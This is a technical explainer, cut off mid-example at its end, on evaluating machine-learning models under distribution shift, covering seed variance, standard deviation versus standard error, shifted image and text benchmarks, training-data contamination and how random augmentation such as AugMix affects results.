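# Testing robustness on several out-of-distribution datasets, with repeated seeds and reported variance

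## What an out-of-distribution evaluation measures, and what a seed controls

An out-of-distribution evaluation measures how well a model performs on data that differ from its training data. Developers run these evaluations because models usually encounter unfamiliar data once they are in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of medical images from other hospitals' machines, lane markings in other cities and speech in other accents. The result depends on which changed data the evaluators choose and on chance. Training uses random numbers, so the same code and data can produce models with different scores.

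### Training data, test data and shift

A model that classifies images or texts learns from labelled examples. Statisticians treat these examples as draws from a probability distribution over pairs of input and label, the *training distribution*. Before training, developers usually set aside a random portion of the examples as the *in-distribution test set*. The share of this set that the model labels correctly estimates its accuracy on further data from the same source, but not on data from elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, liken this estimate to a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

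*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. For input X and label Y, this means P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). A *shifted test set*, or out-of-distribution dataset, is a test set that differs from the training data in a known way. Evaluators can make one by transforming held-out examples, collecting new examples under another protocol, or recording examples with a different instrument.

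Suppose a classifier has learned to name animals from clear photographs, and its in-distribution test set contains more clear photographs. Adding simulated snow to each test photograph creates a shifted test set with the same correct labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies snow and other corruptions to a standard image collection. If the classifier correctly names 90 of 100 animals in the clear photographs and 55 of the same 100 in snow, its accuracy under this shift is 55%, a drop of 35 percentage points.

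In text, for example, a model trained to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable may learn to treat "predictable" as a complaint. When tested on reviews of kitchen appliances, it will misjudge a review that praises an oven for being predictable, although anyone who reads the whole review can tell that the word is a compliment.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides shifts by what changes. Under *covariate shift*, the input distribution P(X) changes but the relation P(Y|X) between input and label stays the same. The survey's example is a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass and then given one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Under *semantic shift*, the relation itself changes, typically because a new class appears, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a fox. That classifier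 has no label for foxes, so its accuracy on them is zero. An accuracy test under shift therefore needs inputs whose true labels the model can give.

The survey also lists ways in which shifts arise. People who assemble a handwriting dataset may discard illegible characters, which real writers still produce. A model that forecasts electricity demand from past usage fails when the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. The label "out-of-distribution" covers all such cases, so it conveys little about any one of them. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by acting in an environment, where the term records a mismatch between training and evaluation without identifying the mechanism that changed.

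### Accuracy, detection and attack

People use "robustness" for at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others. The properties are accuracy on shifted data, detection of unfamiliar inputs by the model or a monitor attached to it, and resistance to inputs that an adversary has crafted to cause errors.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote down the difference between accuracy under ordinary corruption and resistance to attack. For a classifier f, a set C of corruptions and labelled examples (x, y), they define corruption robustness as an average:

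E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

In words: pick a corruption about as often as it occurs in the world, apply it to the test inputs, and record how often the classifier is still right. A common definition of adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

min over δ smaller than b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here δ is a small change to the input, chosen for this particular classifier, and b limits its size. The first quantity describes performance under typical conditions, and the second describes performance under the worst conditions an attacker can create. A classifier can therefore handle random grain in a photograph but fail when someone computes equally faint grain to fool it. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that the literature often used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness.

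Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call adversarial examples perhaps the most extreme form of brittleness to distribution shift. When training is repeated, however, an attacker who tailors inputs to the classifier must search again for each new model, whereas a shifted test set stays fixed, so fifty models can be tested on exactly the same images.

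Detecting unfamiliar inputs is even less like measuring accuracy on shifted data. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently labels an airplane because the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs. In one demonstration, they trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to tell dogs from the classes it knew. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the features gave 0.537. That poor result doesn't show how well the same network would classify a cat in the snow. Conversely, a perfect detector could flag every snowy photograph while the classifier behind it mislabelled them all. An out-of-distribution evaluation in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues' shifted tests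 measures the classifier's accuracy, so detection and attack need separate tests.

### What a seed fixes

A *seed* is the number that starts a random number generator. The generator's output looks random but comes from a deterministic formula, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of draws. A *pipeline* is everything except the seed that determines a trained model: the data, architecture, augmentation, optimiser and settings. A *run* is one complete training of a pipeline with one seed, which produces one model.

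*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) describes several places where training uses these random draws. A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values. The optimiser then works through the examples in small batches in a shuffled order, and because each batch changes the weights slightly, the order affects their final values. Many pipelines use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Many also use stochastic augmentation, which alters training examples with randomly drawn transformations such as crops or mirror images. In principle, changing the seed changes all of these at once.

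In practice, what a seed controls depends on the code. PyTorch is a widely used deep-learning library, and its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018) lists separate commands for seeding the random number generators of PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy, with further instructions for the parallel processes that load data, so it is easy to miss one. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, reports that its seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the generator that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore went through the training examples in the same order, and the paper argues that the spread it reports is a lower bound on the full spread.

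When runs vary only some sources of randomness, it is hard to guess how far the measured spread falls below the full spread, because the effects of the sources do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports language models trained with only the initial weights varying, only the data order varying, or both. Either source alone produced most of the spread in loss that the two produced together, though these estimates are rough, with only five models per condition. This suggests that failing to vary the shuffle seed may have little effect on the spread measured in distribution. However, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that data order and initial weights each strongly affected out-of-distribution accuracy, though neither affected in-distribution accuracy.

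Training twice with the same seed can still produce different models. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. That order varies when several processors share the work. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, describes 24 retrainings with every seed held fixed. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, and in one run by 33%. The study attributes the differences in score mainly to the intended random draws, and only in small part to rounding. PyTorch's developers don't guarantee identical results across versions of the library or types of hardware, and the settings that force identical results on a single machine often slow training.

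Varying the seed over a fixed dataset does not measure how much the model would have changed if the developers had collected another sample of training data from the same source. Bouthillier and colleagues resampled the data and also varied the other sources of variation one at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling produced the most variance, and the initial weights generally contributed less than half as much. *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025) reports the two separately, with 50 trainings from different initial weights and another 50 on different splits of the data.

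### One score as one draw

Bouthillier and colleagues conclude that a benchmark score from a single run is a random draw from the distribution of scores the pipeline could produce on a given test set. Describing that distribution requires summary statistics from several runs.

Suppose five runs of one pipeline, each with a different seed, reach accuracies of 63, 59, 64, 61 and 63% on a shifted test set. Their *mean* is 310/5, or 62%. The *standard deviation across runs* measures how far single runs typically lie from that mean. The deviations are +1, −3, +2, −1 and +1, and their squares (1, 9, 4, 1 and 1) sum to 16. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives 2 percentage points. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the deviations are measured from the mean of these same five scores. The usual explanation, given in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison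 in molecular modeling*, is that once the mean and four of the scores are known, the fifth follows, so only four of the deviations are free to vary.

The *standard error* is the uncertainty of the mean. For k independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of k, here 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. The standard deviation is more relevant to someone who will train the model once and use it, because the next run could easily land at 60 or 64. A researcher who wants to know how good the pipeline is on average needs the standard error, which shrinks with more runs. If the spread stayed the same, twenty runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.45, while the standard deviation would remain near 2.

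The standard error is always smaller than the standard deviation, so an unlabelled "62 ± 0.9" that reports the standard error makes a pipeline look steadier than it is. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, complains that many medical authors choose the standard error for this effect. Dividing by √k also assumes that the runs are independent. If all five runs share a random choice, such as the data order, adding more runs that share it will not average out its influence.

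The run that does best on the in-distribution test set may do poorly on other data. D'Amour and colleagues show why, with an epidemic forecast as their simplest case. In a standard model of contagion, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 0.2 with a D of 10 days. Both pairs fit the early weeks equally well, but the first predicts a peak with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second about 15%. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on the value of D it started from, much as a network's final weights depend on its initial ones.

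They call this condition *underspecification*, meaning that many models fit the in-distribution data equally well but behave differently under shift. When they trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed, the standard deviation across runs was about 0.1 points on the in-distribution test set and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images. Other failures under shift come from the training data. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. One would expect a flaw like that in every run, so a single run might be enough to expose it. Underspecification is harder to catch because the flaw may appear in only some runs.

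Showing that a method is robust therefore takes more than one shifted dataset and more than one run. Robustness to one shift does not guarantee robustness to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur failed to prepare a network for other blurs, and among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 runs, accuracy under one corruption was at best weakly related to accuracy under another. (Those runs all used a single pipeline; the relationship might be stronger across different architectures.) Single runs are also an unreliable way to compare methods. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated researchers who run each of two pipelines once and declare a winner only when the gap is at least as large as a typical published improvement. These researchers missed about 75% of the improvements that were real and large enough to matter, and they declared a winner in about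 10% of the cases without a real difference.

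## Choosing the shifted datasets

The choice of shifted test sets partly determines which method looks most robust. Most of the established shifted image sets are variations on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet has separate validation images, which researchers commonly use as the in-distribution test set. Researchers can test a single ImageNet model on all the variations without retraining it.

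### Kinds of shift

The easiest shift to produce is synthetic corruption, such as simulated snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Each type has five levels of severity, so researchers can measure how quickly accuracy falls as the corruption gets worse. Simulated fog or blur may not resemble the real thing, however. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) checked this for blur by collecting 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, but they made no such collection for snow or fog. Every intervention that improved accuracy on ImageNet-C also improved it on the blurry photographs.

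Another approach is to collect new images by repeating the original dataset's collection process. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this as closely as possible for ImageNet, producing a new test set called ImageNet-V2. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each gain on the old test set went with a larger gain on the new one, so the paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting to the old test set. Hendrycks and colleagues cite later work that found statistical biases in ImageNet-V2's construction and estimated a drop of only 3.6 points after correcting for them. ImageNet-V2 is therefore safer for ranking models than for estimating how much accuracy they lose on new photographs.

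ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the excluded kinds of image in ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, mislabelled 7.9% of the ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet-Sketch (2019) covers a narrower change in style, with line drawings of ImageNet's objects. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so reporting results on both datasets counts some of the same evidence twice.

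Some datasets change the setting in a controlled way. For ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, people photographed household objects against varied backgrounds, in unusual positions and from different viewpoints. StreetView StoreFronts, another dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues, separates the causes more cleanly. Its training images show shops in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, taken with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes the country, the year or the camera and keeps the other two the same. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% in distribution, 28.6% with the old camera, 27.7% on images from 2017, 28.3% on images from 2018, and 56.7% on images from France. A single test set that mixed all three changes would not have shown that the change of country caused nearly all of the increase in error. However, researchers may keep each copy of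 the dataset for only 30 days, which makes it awkward for experiments that retrain a pipeline many times.

When a model is used in a new place, several conditions usually change together. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets with shifts of this kind. One contains pictures from camera traps, which photograph wildlife when triggered by heat or motion. The model learns from some cameras and must identify animals at others, where the light, camera angle, vegetation and mix of species all differ. Another tests tumour detection in tissue images from hospitals that supplied no training data. A third splits product reviews by author, so no reviewer appears in both the training and test data. Its satellite images differ in both date and region, as *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) notes, so a drop in accuracy there has at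 least two possible causes.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 prediction tasks, each with its own shift, for data in tables such as medical and financial records. In a task that involves predicting whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly, a well-tuned standard model lost 34 points of accuracy on pupils from other schools. Accuracy fell by only about 1 point in a different region when the task was to predict whether an adult's income exceeds a threshold.

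BOSS and GLUE-X are similar benchmarks for language, pairing a training dataset for a task, such as judging whether a review is favourable, with test datasets for the same task from other sources. In-distribution accuracy may predict accuracy under shift less well for text than for other data. Gardner and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between the two across their tabular datasets, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work on language tasks in which in-distribution accuracy did not straightforwardly predict accuracy under shift.

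### Why one shifted set is not enough

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four ways of making image models more robust: larger networks, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on more data, and varied augmentation of the training images. All four helped on ImageNet-C and on the real blurry photographs. On ImageNet-R, only larger networks and augmentation made much difference. Hendrycks and colleagues also built DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs that vary in the size, visibility and viewpoint of the garments. No method helped on this dataset beyond what its better in-distribution performance would explain.

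The contrast between datasets is sharpest for augmentation. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment gave the best result on ImageNet-R, cutting a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. AugMix blends randomly chosen simple edits of an image, while DeepAugment passes the image through a second network and randomly disturbs that network's internal workings. On the French storefronts, the error was 56.7% without augmentation and between 55.4% and 59.3% with the four methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried. The published tables give no spread across runs, so the small improvement to 55.4% could be chance. Whether a researcher recommended augmentation would therefore have depended on which of the two datasets they used. One explanation Hendrycks and colleagues offer is that augmentation mainly stops networks from relying on texture. French shops differ in architecture and design, which existing augmentations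 may not imitate.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared more methods and controlled the shifts more closely. They describe each image by its label and by other attributes, such as the hospital that produced it. A shift, in their framework, changes how often the combinations of attributes occur but not how an image with given attributes looks. For an attribute A and one of its values v, they study three cases:

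- Spurious correlation: A and the label go together in training but are independent in the test data.
- Low-data drift: P_train(A = v) is much smaller than P_test(A = v).
- Unseen data: P_train(A = v) = 0, but P_test(A = v) > 0.

Suppose the task is to name coloured shapes. Under a spurious correlation, nearly all the hearts in training are red and nearly all the ellipses are blue, so a model can score well by using colour alone but will fail on a blue heart. Under low-data drift, the training set contains only a handful of red shapes, and under unseen data it contains none.

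Wiles and colleagues applied 19 methods to six datasets and trained more than 85,000 models, with five seeds for each group of settings. No method was best in every case. Under unseen-data shift, for instance, pretraining on ImageNet worked best on datasets of simple objects. On the tumour images from WILDS, the best methods were augmentation and DANN, which trains a network to produce features that do not reveal which hospital an image came from. On the camera traps, two different architectures did best, one of them a plain multilayer network. If Wiles and colleagues had tested only simple objects, pretraining would have looked like the best method in general.

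Wiles and colleagues also tested the transformations in RandAugment, a popular method that picks transformations at random from a list. They trained models with one transformation at a time, applying it to only some of the images. Inverting the colours improved accuracy on two datasets of computer-drawn shapes but reduced it on three others, including the camera traps. Adjusting the colour helped on most datasets but hurt on the tumour images. They suggest that an augmentation helps when it imitates an attribute that actually varies, and otherwise wastes some of the network's capacity. This doesn't fully explain the tumour result, since they also note that hospitals' equipment can stain tissue differently, so one might have expected varied colours to help.

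The difficulty of a shift depends on the task, even within a single dataset. When Wiles and colleagues had networks name shapes in a colour absent from training, results differed between methods. When they reversed the task, asking the networks to name the colour of an unfamiliar shape, every method was almost perfect. Researchers cannot use a shifted test set like the second one to tell good methods from bad ones, however many seeds they run.

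### Augmentations that resemble the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions, because a blur is no longer unfamiliar to a network that has trained on it. Researchers usually comply by removing those exact corruptions from their augmentations. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this is not enough. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on the small images of CIFAR-10, using augmentations that overlay shifted copies of a picture. The overlaid copies look blurred even though no blur was applied, and the networks did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images. Augmentations that changed only colour gave no such gain.

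To test the idea more widely, they needed a measure of resemblance. They took a trained network and recorded its features, the numbers in its last hidden layer, before and after a transformation. If g(x) stands for the features of image x, the effect of a transformation t is its average change over many images:

f(t) = mean over x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Two transformations are similar if their effects lie close together. An augmentation method produces many different transformations, however, and most need not resemble the corruption in the test. Mintun and colleagues therefore used the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest transformation in a large sample S from the method:

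distance = min over a in S of ‖ f(a) − mean f(c) ‖

Here c runs over random instances of the corruption. They chose the minimum because of a separate experiment that mixed impulse noise and motion blur into the training data. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture fell almost to zero, so a network apparently needs only a few similar examples.

They then trained networks with every subset of nine basic transformations, which gives 2^9 = 512 augmentation schemes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6, where 1 would mean that both ranked the schemes identically. The measure worked poorly for a few corruptions, such as changes in brightness. The general pattern still implies that an augmentation can score well on ImageNet-C because it happens to resemble the corruptions there, and that its advantage may disappear on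 other corruptions.

To check this, Mintun and colleagues built a new test set. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image, each at ten severities. So that the new set would not be harder overall, they generated many candidate sets on which a network with only default augmentation had an average error similar to its error on ImageNet-C. They then selected the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

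| Augmentation in training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of the training images, and noise is one of ImageNet-C's four corruption categories. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian beats default augmentation by 8.8 points and AugMix beats it by 8.9. On the new corruptions, those gains fall to 1.1 and 5.3 points. Five training runs of each method, tested only on ImageNet-C, would not have revealed this difference, because every run of a pipeline uses the same augmentation.

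Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation. The models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from the old set to the new one. The lack of a consistent increase supports resemblance as the explanation. Results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it includes. Leaving out two of its ten would have given Patch Gaussian an error of 57.2% and AutoAugment 57.3%, against 57.4% for default augmentation.

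### Assembling and checking the collection

For ImageNet models, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which change image quality and style respectively. A third dataset should test a different kind of shift. Images from another country would add more information than ImageNet-Sketch, whose drawings already appear in ImageNet-R. Teams that know where they will use a model can choose shifts they expect there, such as a new hospital or a later year.

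Researchers should also describe in plain words what each dataset changes. Naming the mathematical type of shift is usually harder because, according to Gardner and colleagues, almost every real shift combines changes in the inputs, the labels and the relation between them in unknown proportions. Another team can check and reproduce a description like "patients from a different hospital" even if nobody knows exactly which of these distributions changed.

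Researchers need to fix training settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of augmentation, before they look at the shifted test scores. Otherwise they will tend to pick settings that happen to suit those test sets, and their scores will overstate performance on unfamiliar data. Wiles and colleagues mostly chose settings by accuracy on held-out in-distribution data, but for unseen hospitals and camera locations they used a second shifted set, separate from the training and test data. This shifted validation set gave slightly better results on the tumour images, while in-distribution validation did slightly better on the camera traps. The ranking of the methods was similar either way.

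A shifted validation set can be too similar to the test set. ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruptions, one for each category, that researchers can use for development. Mintun and colleagues warn that these resemble the 15 test corruptions. They recommend splitting corruptions between validation and test as one would split data, with dissimilar corruptions in each. With only 15 test types, a researcher who tunes on near-copies of them can easily overfit.

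A report should give in-distribution accuracy beside every shifted score, because either number can be misleading on its own. In the ImageNet-R experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues included adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs crafted to fool it. The network's error rose from 7.9% to 25.1% on photographs and from 63.9% to 68.6% on renditions. Because the gap between the two error rates shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, someone looking only at the gap would conclude that the network had become more robust.

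A gain under shift is not always a gain in robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an early deep network for images, with the later ResNet-50. Error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% on clean images, and it also fell on corrupted images, but the rise in error from clean to corrupted images did not shrink. ResNet-50 scored better on ImageNet-C because it was more accurate in general.

Label errors also distort the results, since a correct answer counts as a mistake if the label is wrong. For ImageNet-R, paid annotators picked the images that matched a class, and graduate students then checked the selection by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 of the 1,000 classes partly to reduce such errors. With all 1,000, annotators would have had to tell Norwich terriers from Norfolk terriers in drawings.

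Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a shift has lowered accuracy. Gardner and colleagues required at least 1,000 examples per dataset and a statistically significant drop for well-tuned standard models, but the evidence for some of their shifts is still weak. For example, accuracy at predicting who voted in a presidential election drops by 2.6 points in a different region, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Requiring a drop makes sense for a benchmark that compares methods, because a dataset without one leaves little to improve. It also means the average drop across such a benchmark probably overstates the effect of a typical shift.

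### What is still unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

ImageNet-R works as a shifted test set because ImageNet's annotators left out paintings and drawings. Many newer models train on web-scale datasets without this exclusion, such as the captioned web images used for CLIP (2021) or the public dataset LAION-400M, so their training data may include such images. Hendrycks and colleagues had already encountered this problem with a model pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. It did better on ImageNet-R, but they discounted the result because Instagram contains many renditions.

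Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured how much this exposure matters. They labelled 19,000 images from a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, trained classifiers to tell natural images from renditions, and used them to sort all 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

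They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images, and again after replacing 13 million of these with renditions. Average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was almost the same, at 36.9% and 37.3%. On seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it was 22.0% without renditions in training and 40.5% with them. Training on a random sample of 57 million images from the web collection gave 40.7%. Most of CLIP's apparent advantage on unfamiliar styles therefore came from training on images in those styles. The relative loss on renditions was about the same across training sets of between 4 and 57 million images.

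Deleting copies of the test images from the training data does not solve the problem. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers removed training images that closely resembled those in the test sets, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 11 million renditions remained in that reduced training set, so CLIP still had plenty of other drawings to learn from. They also found that several test sets were mixed. In ImageNet-R, for example, at least 5% of the images were not renditions. After they cleaned the test sets, the contrast grew to 17.8% against 40.8%.

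Training a model from scratch on filtered data gives a clear answer, but it takes a lot of compute, and an evaluator who receives a finished model cannot do it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) assumes that CLIP has probably seen most existing test domains and proposes harder tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to corruptions in *LAION-C*. They searched the LAION data for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred and foggy pictures. They then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of tiny pictures with matching colours, another covers it with patches from other images, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines.

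The new set has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes, and its designers removed ambiguous pictures by hand. They chose the size so that a difference of 3% between two models would be statistically significant. To check that the distortions did not destroy the objects, they trained a large network on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the images with patches, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on those with vertical lines. Most of the images therefore keep enough information for a network to find the right label.

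Showing that the distortions are unfamiliar is harder. Li, Klein and colleagues point out that models do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but this could be because the distortions are hard rather than new. They also compared average image features and found LAION-C further from the web data than ImageNet-C (a distance of about 70 versus 40). The features came from a CLIP model, so the comparison depends on what that model had learned to distinguish. The distances and the visual search together make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, though not that a given model has never seen anything similar.

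The artificial distortions are also less realistic. Few people need a classifier for photographs made of bent vertical lines, and the results of Hendrycks, Wiles and their colleagues give little reason to expect that success there would carry over to a new hospital. Scores from 2025 also go out of date quickly. The best models that Li, Klein and colleagues tested matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, but the general-purpose models they tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have since been replaced by their makers. The images are public, so later models may have trained on them. An evaluator can avoid exact copies by collecting new test images after a model's training data were gathered. But if those images are drawings, their style will not be new to a model trained on millions of other drawings.

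## How random augmentation makes training depend on the seed

Random augmentation gives each run its own version of the training data. Developers choose the possible transformations and the rules for combining them, and the seed determines which ones each image receives. Researchers who varied only the augmentation seed found that this could produce almost as much variation between runs as varying all sources of randomness together. In one experiment, however, removing augmentation made runs differ more.

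### AugMix, draw by draw

AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends simple edits of an image, such as rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). It is a useful example because almost every step involves a random draw.

The AugMix training pipeline first applies a random crop and a random left-right flip to each photograph, as most image pipelines do. AugMix then runs the photograph through a fixed number of *chains* (three by default), each a short sequence of operations. The table lists everything that AugMix draws at random to make one altered copy.

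| Random draw | Rule | One possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the three chains | Any positive weights that sum to 1, all equally likely | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Operations in each chain | Three picks from the list | First chain: rotate, shift, posterise |
| Length of each chain | Use the first one, two or three picks, equally likely | First chain: one, so only rotate |
| Severity of each operation | Uniform over the operation's range | Rotate by −15° |
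| Weight of the original photograph | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.4 |

AugMix adds up the results of the chains pixel by pixel, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and then blends in the original photograph x with weight m:

x_aug = w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x)

x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug

With the outcomes in the table, the finished copy is 40% original photograph, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues blend several short chains because one long chain can distort an image until it looks unrealistic.

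AugMix makes two such copies with separate draws, and the training loss uses them together with the original:

loss = L(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig; p₁; p₂)

Here L is the usual classification loss on the original photograph, and the three p's are the class probabilities that the network predicts for the original and the two copies. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. To compute it, one takes their average M and then averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between each prediction and M:

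JS = ⅓ ( KL[p_orig‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M] )

Randomness enters the formula only through the copies. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.7 on the first copy and 0.5 on the second, with the rest going to "cat". The average is 0.7, and JS is about 0.068. If milder augmentations had left all three predictions at 0.9, JS would have been zero and this term would have contributed nothing to the weight update.

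Making one augmented copy of an image takes roughly 20 random numbers. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks in the AugMix experiments trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, with two augmented copies of each image per epoch, so a single run used about 200 million random numbers for augmentation alone.

Other methods involve fewer random choices. RandAugment picks its operations at random but uses one strength for all of them, which developers tune in advance. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, choosing at random which images to pair and how much of each to keep.

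Text pipelines can replace randomly chosen words with randomly chosen synonyms, and a bad choice can change the correct label. For example, replacing "predictable" with "dull" in a favourable review of an oven turns praise into a complaint. Pipelines can also use a language model to paraphrase each sentence. The model usually samples its words one at a time from a probability distribution, so a different seed can give a different sentence, and an early change affects every word after it.

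### Fresh draws and frozen datasets

Bouthillier and colleagues describe training with stochastic augmentation as optimisation of an expected value over augmented versions of the training set. For a network with weights w, a training set S and a random transformation a, one can write it like this:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) in S of E over a ~ P_aug of L( f_w(a(x)), y )

P_aug is the distribution that the augmentation rules define. The expectation cannot be computed exactly, because a method like AugMix can produce an unlimited number of versions of each image. Instead, the optimiser samples a new transformation each time it uses an image and takes a step based on the result. Every run therefore has the same objective, and the seed changes only the steps taken to optimise it.

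A frozen dataset works differently. Here the developers draw one transformation aᵢ for each image, save the results and train on the saved files:

minimise over w: average over i of L( f_w(aᵢ(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

Once the random draws are saved, they become part of the training objective. If five runs share one frozen dataset, their spread reflects differences in initial weights and data order but not in the augmentation, even though its designers describe it as random. All five scores may be slightly high or low because of the particular draws that were saved.

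The remedy is to regenerate the dataset for every run. Mintun and colleagues did this for five runs with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that an algorithm has repainted in other visual styles, using a new seed each time. The average error on ImageNet-C was 52.4%, with a standard deviation across runs of only 0.1 points, so the choice of styles seems to have mattered little there. The runs started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which may also have kept their results similar.

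Training with AugMix on CIFAR-10 normally uses about 5 million different transformations, but Mintun and colleagues found that drawing repeatedly from a fixed random list of around 1,000 gave the same average error on corrupted images. Their experiment compared averages, so two such lists could still lead to different results on a particular corruption.

Regenerating the augmented data is harder with paraphrases because a language model must rewrite the whole training set each time. It takes less compute to generate several paraphrases of each sentence once and choose among them at random during training. The runs then share the same pool of paraphrases, so researchers who do this should say so when they report the spread across seeds.

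### From the draws to the predictions

A model with two weights can show how a random draw affects the predictions. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes an object's shape and x₂ the colour of the background. In every training example, x₁ is 1, the background is neutral (x₂ = 0) and the right answer is 1. At each step, the optimiser adds 0.1 × (right answer − prediction) × xᵢ to each weight wᵢ.

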